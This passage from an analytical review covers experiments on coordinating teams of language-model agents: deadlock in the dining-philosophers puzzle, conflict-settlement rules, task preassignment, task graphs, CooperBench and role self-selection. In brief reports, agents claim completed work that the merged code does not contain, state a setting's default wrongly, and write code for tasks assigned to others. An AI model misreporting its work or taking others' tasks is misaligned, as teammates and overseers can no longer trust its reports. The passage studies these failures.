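With even odds, this probability is 25% for three agents and about 6% for five. If each agent goes left nine times in ten, it is 73% for three and 59% for five. The risk over an episode of 30 timesteps is higher than these figures because the agents have many chances to all choose the same direction. By the same formula, ten agents should deadlock less often than five. This is because the puzzle counts only a complete circle as failure, so we can infer little from it about ten agents editing one code base.

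Letting neighbouring agents exchange short messages gave no reliable benefit. With five agents acting at once, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65% when messages were allowed. Claude's rose from 55% to 60% and Grok's fell from 70% to 60%, but both changes are within the noise. One reason messages didn't help is that each arrives a timestep late, after its sender has already acted. The agents also often didn't do what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its stated intentions only 29% of the time in this condition.

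### How waiting defeats a turn order

A turn order only gives agents information, which they can fail to use. This may explain Claude's 60% under turns, which looks odd because an agent that can see what has just happened should be able to avoid completing the circle.

With the forks numbered as before, suppose agents 1 to 4 take forks 1 to 4 in turn, each from its left. Agent 5 sits between forks 5 and 1, so it finds fork 5 free and fork 1 taken. Taking fork 5 looks harmless because agent 5 can't see that all the others hold one fork each, but it deadlocks the table on the fifth move. Acting in turn has led to the same deadlock that acting simultaneously would have.

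If agent 5 holds back instead, agent 4 can take fork 5, eat and return two forks. If agent 4 waits, perhaps out of politeness, the table is unchanged and agent 5 faces the same temptation again. One agent that keeps waiting with a fork in its hand, when it could finish its meal or put the fork down, can therefore cancel the benefit of the order for everybody. A robust turn order needs a rule about what an agent must do with its turn, such as releasing its fork if it can't get the second one.

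DPBench may also make deadlock look more final than it was. An episode ends as soon as each agent holds one fork, on the assumption that no agent would put its fork down at the next step, although every agent could. The assumption may not matter much with a symmetrical team, because agents that all put their forks down together may all reach the same way again. But some of the recorded deadlocks might have ended if the episodes had continued.

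### Turns cost time and save decisions

Meals per timestep are not directly comparable between simultaneous action and turn-taking, because all five agents act in one timestep when they act simultaneously, whereas each agent's action takes its own timestep when they take turns. GPT-5.2's team of five ate 0.446 meals per timestep when acting simultaneously and 0.115 when taking turns, almost a fourfold difference.

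| GPT-5.2, five agents, no messages | Acting at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per timestep | 5 | 1 |
| Full rounds in 30 timesteps | 30 | 6 |
| Meals per timestep | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Meals per 100 decisions | 8.9 | 11.5 |

Which mode is more efficient depends on whether time or model calls are scarcer. Five models can run in parallel, so a simultaneous timestep takes roughly as long as a single turn, and the turn-taking team is about four times slower. But it makes only a fifth as many model calls in the same time and gets more meals from each one. Somebody who pays by the call and has no deadline might prefer turns even if deadlock were impossible.

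Turn-taking avoided deadlock, but it was so slow that many agents went hungry. In an average episode, the team ate about 3.5 meals, and nearly two of its five members ate nothing.

Throughput also makes simultaneous action look better than it is, because it is averaged only over the steps before a deadlock. With three agents, GPT-5.2 agents ate 0.243 meals per timestep when acting simultaneously and 0.107 when taking turns. But the simultaneous team deadlocked in 19 of 20 episodes, after about eight steps on average, so it ate roughly two meals per episode. The turn-taking team kept going for all 30 steps and ate about three.

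The difference in timesteps also weakens the comparison of deadlocks. In 30 timesteps, five agents taking turns play only six rounds, while five agents acting at once play 30. When GPT-5.2's simultaneous team of five deadlocked, it did so at timestep 12 on average, after twice as many rounds as the turn-taking team ever played. Its deadlock rates of 25% for simultaneous action and 0% for turns are therefore not directly comparable. The results with three agents are better evidence for taking turns, because the turn-taking agents played ten full rounds and never deadlocked, while the simultaneous agents usually deadlocked in fewer than ten.

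### A second test of turns

*GRPO Does Not Close the Multi-Agent Coordination Gap* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) used the same puzzle with newer models, which acted only in turns. Each of five agents acts once per round, in an order that the program reshuffles every round, and an episode lasts five rounds. Eating is a separate action here, so a meal takes three actions. Each agent has five actions, so it can eat at most once, and a perfect team would eat five meals. Each model played 30 episodes at this table size. The meal counts below are calculated from the published throughput, which this study defines as a share of 25 possible actions and which can't be compared with DPBench's figures.

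| Model | Episodes that deadlocked | Average meals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

In both studies, some models deadlocked even when agents took turns, but the results for each company's models differed. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked in turns with five agents in DPBench, while its successor GPT-5.4 did so in more than half of its episodes in the later study. The Claude models deadlocked less often in the later study than in DPBench. The two studies also gave agents different instructions. DPBench tells its agents to coordinate, avoid deadlock and share meals fairly, whereas the later study tells each agent to eat as many meals as possible and mentions deadlock as a risk. The later study also changes the order of play from round to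 round and adds an eating action that keeps forks in use for longer. Any of these differences could matter more than the model, so the results don't establish that one company's models got worse and another's got better. The later study has no simultaneous condition, so it can't show how much taking turns helped.

Mistral-Small's result shows why a low deadlock rate needs a second measure alongside it. Its agents deadlocked in only 5 of 30 episodes, but none of them ate in any of the 30. The scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so they scored 0.83, almost level with the best team. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 produced no usable actions and scored a perfect 1.0. A rule that stops every agent from acting will also score highly on a test that counts only conflicts, because it prevents them all.

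Training didn't teach the agents an order either. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on the puzzle itself with GRPO, which rewards the better attempts within a group. The trained model deadlocked in 27 of 30 episodes and the original in 26. This is weak evidence about what training could achieve, because it comes from one short run of 16 steps, scored by the formula that rewards inaction, and the model was saved after its training performance had peaked.

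Unlike DPBench, this study numbers the forks in its instructions. Each agent was told which two forks it sat between, such as forks 4 and 5, so it could have taken the lower-numbered one first. Deadlock is impossible if every agent does this, so in each deadlocked episode at least one agent did not follow that order.

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because *TraceFix* (2026) had a language model write the coordination rules for seven dining philosophers in advance, and the model's first attempt included a correct rule for the order of taking forks. These models evidently find it easier to design an order for the whole table than to arrive at one separately during the game, when each agent sees only two forks. It is therefore natural for one model or person to write the rule before work starts and give it to every agent. The puzzle makes this approach easier because the forks are few,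 clearly separate and known before the first move.

### Letting the environment choose a winner

Actions can have an order even when agents all submit their requests at once, because the program running the environment can decide which requests succeed. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) compared five rules for doing this. One rule rejects every agent involved in a contest. Another processes the requests one at a time in the order of a list, updating the environment after each. The other three pick a winner for each contested place and then carry out all the successful moves together. Of these three, one uses a fixed ranking, one uses random tickets, and one uses a ranking that rotates at every step.

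In the main test, six agents have to reach their destinations through a doorway within 24 steps. The agents are simple scripts that follow the shortest path without planning around each other, and no language model is involved. Each rule ran 24 times. The last column comes from a separate test of 120 random one-step situations, in which an exhaustive search found that 495 moves were possible in total.

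| Rule | Agents that arrived | Agents with a long wait | Runs in which all six arrived | Moves allowed, out of 495 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all contenders | 31% | 69% | 0% | 465 |
| One at a time, in list order | 90% | 4% | 50% | 451 |
| Fixed ranking | 92% | 8% | 62.5% | 487 |
| Random tickets | 90% | 7% | 62.5% | 488 |
| Rotating ranking | 89% | 8% | 50% | 487 |

A long wait means at least eight failed attempts to move in a row. The four rules that let an agent through differ little from each other, given only 24 runs, and none is best on every measure. The gap between those four and the first rule is much larger. The share of agents that reached their destinations was 59 percentage points higher with random tickets than with rejection (95% interval 50 to 68).

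Rejecting everybody does badly because the agents stay where they were, and those following a fixed script then ask for the same place again. In another task, four agents had to visit a shared central spot and go home. All of them finished under every rule except rejection, under which none did. Rejection looks much better in the one-step test, where it allowed more moves than processing the list in order, because agents can't repeat a rejected request within a single step. Designers who judge a conflict rule one decision at a time could easily miss this weakness.

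Going through a list has a different fault, which is that it can reject a move into a place that is about to become free. In a queue where every agent wants to step forward and the place at the front is free, the request of the agent at the back fails if the program processes it first, because the agent ahead hasn't moved yet. In the test with such a queue, agents needed 5.2 steps on average to arrive under this rule and 3.2 under all the others.

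The result also depends on the order of the list. Chen and colleagues tried all 720 orders of six requests and found up to six different outcomes from the same intentions. The other rules gave one outcome each time, as long as the rankings and tickets stayed the same. This matters for language models because their response times vary. If requests join the list as they arrive, the quickest model gets priority even though nobody decided that it should.

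None of the rules that pick a winner was optimal. Random tickets allowed 488 of the 495 possible moves and missed the best combination in 6 of the 120 situations. A winner may be unable to move because an agent further along is blocked, and the program doesn't then give the place to the loser. For most purposes, a shortfall of about 1% would be acceptable for a rule this simple.

We don't yet know how language models would behave under these rules. After a refusal, a model might step aside, which would make rejection look better, or it might argue, give up or try something worse. Chen and colleagues searched 30 archived runs in which language models controlled between 6 and 23 agents. The usable parts contained 5,379 decisions and 150 moves, but two agents never made valid requests for the same place, so applying the five rules to those decisions gave identical positions every time. A live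 trial produced one contested step before a server error ended it. The archived runs therefore cannot test the rules, though they illustrate that an order of action brings no benefit in work where agents seldom meet.

### Working at the same time in a fixed order

Lyu and colleagues tested pairs of agents on office tasks and on repairing a live server cluster, which are closer to real work than the toy problems of the doorway and the dining table. The safest arrangement, running one agent after the other, was slow here too, and locks were barely faster. Another standard method lets both agents work freely and makes one start again if they conflict. It was slower than running them one after the other, at 0.93 times the speed, and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

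Lyu and colleagues built a system that puts the agents in a fixed order at launch but lets them all start at once. Each agent sees changes made by those ranked before it but not by those ranked after it. If the first-ranked agent changes something that the second has already read, the system notifies the second, which decides whether its plan is affected and repairs only the parts that are. Notices go only to later-ranked agents, so the agents can't keep correcting each other forever. When two changes reach the environment in the wrong order, the software undoes them and reapplies them in the right one.

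The case of the faulty service copy, where one agent was repairing services while another was copying one, shows the effect:

| Method | Time | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Start again after a conflict | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Order fixed at launch, work at the same time | 32.8 s | Yes |

Under the last method, the copying agent learned that the original had changed, so it corrected one setting in its copy. Over ten pairs of tasks with ten trials each, the method was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after the other and used about 15% more tokens. In five of the 100 trials, the agent that received a notice misjudged whether the notice mattered.

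These figures are promising, but the setting was favourable. The original tasks never collided, so Lyu and colleagues wrote a conflicting partner task for each one. The experiment therefore shows what happens once agents conflict, but not how often they do. Every test had only two agents, both running DeepSeek v4 flash, a budget model. A larger team would have more notices to read and more chances to misjudge them. The system also requires a declaration of what each tool reads and changes, and agents exploring an unfamiliar code base often lack that information in advance.

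The system holds back actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every agent ranked earlier has finished. Agents therefore still have to wait their turn for these actions.

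## Experiments on dividing tasks before work begins

A team can also try to avoid conflicts by giving each agent its own tasks, so that all can work at once. In March 2026, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this on teams of one to five agents. All agents in a team ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team had to write twenty short Python functions, each in its own file, for a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a drawing program. Some functions built on others. In the most parallel version of each job, two functions formed a chain and the other eighteen were independent. The chain had ten functions in the middle version and sixteen in the most serial one.

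For the preassigned teams, an ordinary program divided the functions among the agents before the run. It gave each chain to a single agent and assigned the remaining functions in rotation. Every agent received a list of its own tasks and an instruction not to claim anyone else's. In the self-assigning teams, the agents claimed functions themselves during the run. In both kinds of team, the software refused a claim on a function until that function's dependencies were done.

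| Median result | Preassigned | Self-assigning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay caused by the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

A speed below 1 means the typical self-assigning team took longer than one agent working alone. Agents encountered the failed tests while they were working, so these failures measure disruption during the work, not the quality of the finished code.

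Three kinds of file conflict caused much of the disruption in the self-assigning teams. Two agents sometimes wrote to the same file in the same round, and one silently erased the other's version. Agents also replaced files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, or wrote functions before the functions they depended on existed. The teams had a file lock, but it probably applied only during each write, so an agent could still overwrite a teammate's version once the lock was released.

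The rule about claims had a similar gap, because it didn't control what agents wrote. In one team of four, a Claude agent reported for thirteen rounds in a row that it was blocked on task 5, and added that it had already written the code for tasks 6 to 16. Symmetry also caused trouble. In the first round of another run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same number-formatting function, and one planned to round to two decimal places while another planned on three.

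Self-assigning teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing a task. Preassigned agents wasted effort as well, mainly when one agent was working through a long chain of tasks and the others had none left. In one such run, 45% of replies contributed nothing, including "Great job Dev1 on completing task-10!" On the most serial jobs, preassigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and were only 1.13 times as fast.

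### Slow agents and ideal conditions

Preassignment did worse when an agent was slow, because a fixed division can't move work away from a stalled agent. In a self-assigning team, a faster agent can pick up the next free task. The delay in preassigned teams was 3.91 seconds per round when ten functions formed a chain, compared with 1.73 seconds on the most parallel jobs. Part of the delay may come from how the program divided the work, since one agent was still writing functions while its teammates had finished and sent only short replies. The delays were too small to cancel the preassigned teams' lead in overall speed.

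The conditions suited preassignment unusually well. Mieczkowski and colleagues had set the dependencies themselves, so the program that divided the work had complete information about them. Each function had its own file, so reserving a task also reserved a file. The instructions also specified each function's inputs and outputs exactly, which left agents little to agree on. The experiment is good evidence that a correct division helps, but it can't show how often a team could find one for a job whose dependencies nobody has worked out.

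The scoring had two weaknesses. Runs that hit the time limit were repeated up to twice and dropped if they still failed, which favoured the self-assigning teams because all 91 repeats were theirs. The true gap in speed is therefore probably wider than the gap between the medians. Agents also reported their own tasks as complete, and the software didn't check that the tests passed.

### A plan that agents can change

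When dependencies between tasks only become clear during the work, a team needs a way to revise its plan. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called LATTE, with one lead agent and four workers. The lead first draws up a dependency graph. Each task has a status, such as pending, in progress or done, and may have an owner. A task is ready to start when it is pending and everything it depends on is done.

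One of the test jobs was to extend a text-processing library. Its graph could develop like this:

| Already done | Ready to start | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Changes to two existing classes | 2 |
| Both classes | Five new modules | 4 |
| All five modules | The module that joins them together | 1 |

When five modules are ready and there are four workers, one module waits until a worker is free. Workers without a ready task stay inactive, which saves the tokens that idle agents in the earlier experiment used for congratulating each other.

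Any agent may add a task that turns up during the work, along with its dependencies. Only the lead may assign a task to a worker, take it back, close it on the owner's behalf or order a check of finished work. Workers can claim ready tasks that no other agent owns and mark their own tasks as done. If a worker takes no action for four rounds, the lead receives a warning and can release that worker's task for another agent.

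The agents work in parallel within each round, but a single program applies their changes to the graph one at a time. If two workers claim the same task, the worker whose claim is handled first gets it, and the other gets an error and has to choose again. Applying changes this way keeps the graph consistent, because no agent can overwrite it with an old copy. The paper also describes the lead as accepting or rejecting the workers' proposed changes, but the published procedure has no rejection step and applies the changes directly.

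The graph reserves tasks but not files. The lead's instructions warn against running two tasks at once if both write to the same function, but no graph operation checks for this, so a lead that misses the overlap can still send two workers to the same code.

### What a frozen plan costs

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other kinds of team on three jobs, running 300 trials in all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each team had five agents. The jobs were to extend the library, fix eight bugs in a signal-processing program, and find three planted patterns in 400 employees' records, in which the column names gave no clue to the contents.

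| Team | Average score | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 80% | 148,000 | 3.5 min |
| No leader | 74% | 419,000 | 3.7 min |
| Leader directing by message | 70% | 379,000 | 5.9 min |
| Plan frozen before work | 58% | 297,000 | 6.0 min |
| Fixed pipeline of job roles | 34% | 397,000 | 11.5 min |

The team with a frozen plan is the closest to a preassigned team, and its results depended heavily on the job. It matched LATTE's 40% on the library, where the agents knew from the start which functions to write. On the employee records it scored 88% against LATTE's 96%, and on the bugs 44% against 100%. Debugging is hard to divide in advance because some repairs can't be tested until others are finished, and a failed test may reveal unplanned work.

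Preassigned teams did better in the March experiment, but there a program that knew every dependency divided the work. Here a language model had to guess the dependencies before anyone had looked at the problem, so the two results don't contradict each other. Even a leaderless team scored higher than the team with the frozen plan.

Under the frozen plan, workers couldn't claim tasks, the lead couldn't take a task back from a stalled worker, and nobody could add a repair task after a failed test. The trials can't show which of these restrictions hurt performance, but taking tasks back was probably important. Leads did so in 36% of LATTE trials, and the average task took 39 seconds under LATTE, compared with 76 under the frozen plan. The slowest 5% of tasks took at least 130 seconds under LATTE and at least 294 under the frozen plan.

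LATTE's lead over leaderless teams in score and time could be due to chance (p = 0.16 and 0.34), but it had a clearer advantage in reducing waste and conflict, and used about a third as many tokens. LATTE agents replaced a teammate's earlier work 4.3 times per trial, compared with 22.8 times in teams whose leader directed them by message and 35.4 times in leaderless teams. Some of those overwrites may have been legitimate corrections. That is less likely when two agents write to the same function at the same time, which happened once per trial with LATTE, 8.5 times in message-directed teams and 11.5 times in leaderless ones.

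Neither of the other two kinds of team had a task list, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction a plain shared list would have achieved. The pipeline's low score is also hard to interpret, because it used a 2023 version of MetaGPT, software that hands documents from one job role to the next, and tended to put its output in places the tests didn't check.

### Turning a label into a share

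Teams without a coordinator can still divide work if every agent applies the same rule. Yuan and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with DivvyBench, a set of simple tasks such as collecting coloured balls. Two agents have ten steps to take eight targets. They act simultaneously and can't exchange messages. For some targets, the agents have to split up, because they get nothing if both pick the same one. Other targets need both agents at once.

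Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" had no effect by itself. With sampling randomness set to zero, the agents failed every episode that required them to divide the targets. Both kept picking the same ball, even after they collided.

Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice helped only partly, because an agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly repeats its own reasoning. If both expect the other to take the red ball, both may switch to the blue one. When the agents had to divide the targets, their predictions were right about 30% of the time. When both had to pick the same target, their predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but agents could usually do this task without predictions.

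Yuan and colleagues then had each agent work out how to divide the task among the whole team before acting. The agent first decides whether the roles already give everyone a part, and whether the agents must work on each target together, separately or in sequence. It then divides the work accordingly and takes its own role's share. With eight balls, for example, the Leader might take the first four on the list and the Follower the last four.

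| Episodes completed | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent predicts its partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Each agent derives shares from role and scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

These figures come from 150 episodes of each type, run with some sampling randomness. A further test, again with zero randomness and targets to divide, kept the method and changed only the agents' labels. Agents with identical descriptions completed 0.7% of episodes, agents called "A0" and "A1" completed 92.7%, and agents called "Leader" and "Follower" completed all of them. Even a good rule for working out each agent's share therefore needs some label to tell the agents apart.

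The method also completed 98% to 100% of episodes with three other models, and it worked in teams of up to five agents. It was less reliable when the agents saw the targets in different orders. When one agent's list was reversed, success on episodes with both kinds of target fell to 83%. Many agents compensated by sorting the targets alphabetically, although nobody had told them to use that order.

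Agents could complete an episode despite conflicts. When they had to divide the targets, about 15% of their steps took no target. The ten-step limit left room for this, since two agents that never collide need only four steps. A team editing files might not be able to tolerate even one such collision.

Agents can also divide a resource correctly but start from the wrong amount. Yuan and colleagues ran a game in which five agents harvest from a shared stock that regrows, such as fish, and can together safely take about half of it each round. With derived shares, the stock lasted for 85% of the twelve rounds on average, against 32% when agents predicted each other. In longer games, however, the stock sometimes collapsed in a single round because the agents divided all of it by five, instead of the half they could safely take.

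### Separate features in the same code

Real programming work is usually harder to divide than coloured balls. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks from twelve open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same version of a library. They work in separate copies and can message each other at any time, but each sees only the description of its own feature. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent has to add both features itself.

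| Model | One agent adds both | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 tasks (48%) | 183 tasks (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Pairs of the two leading models succeeded a little more than half as often as one agent. Each agent in a pair was assigned a feature before work began, but both could change the same code. Khatua and colleagues had chosen features that affect the same parts of a program, and even correct solutions written separately by people conflicted in 77% of the tasks. The average feature changed only 52 lines in one or two files, so it was often impossible to give each agent its own file.

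Besides not needing a partner, the single agent in this comparison can read both descriptions and never has to merge anything. The gap therefore measures how much performance drops when closely linked work is split between agents with different information, and poor teamwork causes only part of that drop. When two features are this small and entangled, it may be best to assign both to one agent.

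### Why messages prevented clashes but not failures

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages. With GPT-5, messages raised the share of pairs that passed after an ordinary merge from 14% to 20%. Where an ordinary merge didn't work, the researchers tried keeping both agents' lines, then used a small language model to resolve any remaining conflicts. After these repairs, 28% of pairs passed with or without messages. No model gained significantly from messages, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them.

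Messages seem mainly to have prevented clashes that the merging software could repair anyway. They might therefore be more useful for pairs without such software than the final scores indicate. The remaining failures came from code that merged but didn't work together.

In one case, two agents were extending a Jinja function that sorts items into groups. Jinja is a Python tool for generating text. One agent had to add a setting, off by default, that treats "CA" and "ca" as different. The other had to add a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belonged in the same line of code, which lists the function's inputs. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit.

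To avoid a clash, the second agent added both settings to its own copy, but it wrongly reported that the first was on by default. Its partner didn't notice the error, and the pair failed. The agents had agreed where to write but not what the code should do, and one sentence giving the correct default would have prevented the failure.

The instructions may have encouraged this. They told agents to prevent merge conflicts and to name exact files and line numbers, but didn't ask them to agree on how the features should behave. Agents that followed this advice had fewer merge conflicts, which occurred in 29% of pairs when an agent's first message contained a plan and in 52% otherwise. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may have been easier to plan, but the difference also appeared in seven of eight groups of tasks with similar difficulty.

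### Promises that partners could not check

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and traced 42% of them to agents that had been told of a partner's plan but didn't account for it. Another 32% involved broken commitments, and 26% came from poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't see the agent's copy of the code. Agents working in separate copies thus have more difficulty telling whether a teammate has done what it said.

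Some successful pairs divided the work further. They agreed who would handle which part, split a file into line ranges, or chose between two complete plans that one of them had proposed. These arrangements worked best when they were specific and both agents confirmed them. The agents had instructions to divide files into separate line ranges, so only agreeing on roles and choosing between plans, both of which were rare, look spontaneous, although Khatua and colleagues call all three behaviours unprompted.

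In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline would be normal if each additional agent brings another feature that has to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of passing, a 69% success rate with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual drop was steeper, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

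This may be less of a problem for newer models. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, found a smaller decline, from 49% with two agents to 43% with four, averaged across models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as teams grew. Collecting all the agents' information in one place improved coordination more than letting them exchange messages.

### Results with later models

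The gap between one agent and two has also narrowed in some later CooperBench runs. The benchmark's own project, CooperBench (2026), published these results in May:

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| The same team without its protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

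With about 650 tasks per arrangement, the gap between one agent and two equals could be due to chance, but the ten-point gap between equals and a team with a lead is much less likely to be. The structured teams differed from the equals in several ways, so the results don't show whether the lead, the task list or the shared notes caused the larger gap, though the protocol evidently didn't. The structured teams got more tasks right but were slower than one agent.

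A later paper, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared arrangements of agents on 47 CooperBench tasks, using the same model throughout. One agent solved 26 tasks, and two equals using the benchmark's official system still solved fewer. Two agents using Relic, the system that Du and colleagues built, solved 28, but a lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be due to chance.

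Du and colleagues also ran Relic on the full benchmark, except for 183 of the 652 tasks, which they considered broken. Relic passed 79% of the remaining 469, and they describe this as the best reported result for a team of equals. If the broken tasks fail under any arrangement, they lowered all the scores in the January study but didn't affect the ratio between the scores for one agent and two.

*Claim Plane* (2026) addresses the cause of the problem more directly. Agents declare which code they intend to change and update the declaration as they work, and the system decides whether two declarations can coexist. Agents would then reserve code as well as features. The design dates from July 2026, when its main test, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, had not yet been run.

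Relic turns lessons from earlier work into rules. For example, if changes to shared code keep breaking a teammate's work, the agents can adopt a rule that somebody must review such changes before they are merged. Du and colleagues tested whether new teams benefit from rules that others had learned, using GPT-5.6 Terra and 30 runs per condition. Teams without the rules got 25% of the tested behaviour right. Teams that received them as text got 35%, and teams whose software also built the rules into the choice of actions and the checks on shared work got 41%.

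## Experiments on job titles, hierarchies and self-chosen roles

Designers of agent teams have often copied the structure of a company. In 2023, two systems for writing software, MetaGPT and ChatDev, gave their agents job titles and a fixed working order. In *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), a product manager writes the requirements, an architect designs the program, a project manager hands out the tasks, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. These agents pass each other documents in a set format, whereas ChatDev's agents hold conversations. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) later catalogued how such teams break down, using more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems. It distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the design of the system, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or faulty checks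 on the work. Agents rarely stepped out of their roles, and an earlier version of the paper put disobeying a role at 0.5% of failures.

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT's job roles by removing some of them on two tasks. With only the engineer, the code scored 1 on a scale from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless), and people had to correct it ten times. With the product manager, architect and project manager added, it scored 4 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. But each role brought an extra planning step and an extra document, so the test doesn't show whether the job titles or the planning improved the code. A single agent that wrote the same documents before coding might have done as well. MetaGPT came last in the later comparison with LATTE, where Mieczkowski and colleagues noted as a drawback that each role works from the previous role's document and not from the shared files.

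When Cemri and colleagues tightened ChatDev's prompts about roles and rank, the share of programming tasks it solved rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Changing the workflow instead raised it to 40.6%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 32 tasks, in which case ChatDev solved two more tasks with the new workflow than with the new prompts.

### Self-chosen roles in a fixed order

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) argues that designers should stop assigning roles to agents. It compares four main protocols, which differ in who chooses the roles and what each agent knows when it acts. The last two columns of the table give the cost for a team of 16.

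| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it acts | Model calls | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everybody | The role and phase it has been given | 17 | 2 |
| Sequential | Each agent for itself, in a fixed order | The finished work of every agent before it | 16 | 16 |
| Broadcast | Each agent for itself | The roles that the others say they intend to take | 32 | 2 |
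| Shared | Each agent for itself | Who took which role in earlier tasks | 16 | 1 |

Under the sequential protocol, an agent may also decide that it has nothing to add and sit the task out.

The tasks were fictional business problems that required a written answer, such as a plan for moving a company to stricter network security. The hardest ones set a chief executive against the legal and finance departments and had no single right answer. A separate language model graded each answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. Dochkina added up the four grades and divided by 16, so scores run from 0.25 to 1.

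| Protocol | Pilot (8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini) | Larger test (16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

In the larger test, the sequential team got 14.0 of 16 points and the coordinator's team got 12.3. This 1.7-point gap is easier to interpret than the 14% advantage Dochkina reports, because a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 0.25 instead of zero. The gaps were similar with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

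The lowest scores in the pilot fit the theory of symmetry, since agents under the shared protocol duplicated one another's roles. Having agents announce their intentions first hardly helped. Under the sequential protocol, each agent responds to existing work. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each club picks players knowing all the earlier picks.

### Whether the order or the freedom helped

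Unlike the coordinator's protocol, the sequential protocol has agents act in a fixed order and choose their own roles. Dochkina doesn't report results for a team that acted in the same order with assigned roles, so the main comparison can't show which difference mattered.

A smaller test with eight agents comes closer to isolating the freedom to choose:

| Model | Self-chosen roles | Fixed roles |
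|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.594 | 0.574 |
| GLM-5 | 0.519 | 0.574 |

When agents chose their own roles, Claude agents scored about a third of a point higher out of 16 and GLM-5 agents scored nearly a full point lower. Yet GLM-5 gained 1.4 points from the sequential protocol in the other test. The two tests used different team sizes, so their results can't be directly subtracted, but most of the sequential protocol's advantage probably came from letting agents see finished work. Dropping assigned roles may have added little for Claude, the stronger model, and hurt GLM-5, the weaker one.

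Dochkina concludes that only models above some threshold of ability should organise themselves. This is plausible, but only one weaker model showed the reversal, and she gives no significance test for it. She explains it by saying that weaker models misjudge what they are good at. Claude agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. Elsewhere she writes that weak models sit out too often, which doesn't fit GLM-5's figure.

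The self-chosen roles were also little more than labels. Teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over the experiment, but an agent with a new role name didn't necessarily do different work.

The experiment provides limited evidence about conflicts because the agents only contributed text to an answer and had no shared files or servers to damage. Bad organisation could make the document worse but could not cause a lost update. The judges were all language models, and Dochkina acknowledges that they may prefer long answers. That preference could well favour a team whose members each build on everything written before them.

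The size of the experiment is also unclear. The abstract gives 25,000 tasks, but the counts in the table of experiments add up to 20,810 (660 + 8,020 + 12,130). The smaller number refers to "unique configurations" in the text but to tasks in the table. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison of the sequential and coordinator protocols, which used 120 tasks per model.

Even if working in sequence has a real advantage, it is slower. Sixteen agents working this way need 16 steps, while a team with a coordinator needs two. Dochkina suggests letting agents work in small batches, with each batch seeing the finished work of earlier ones, but she hasn't tested this.

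### Teams with and without a leader

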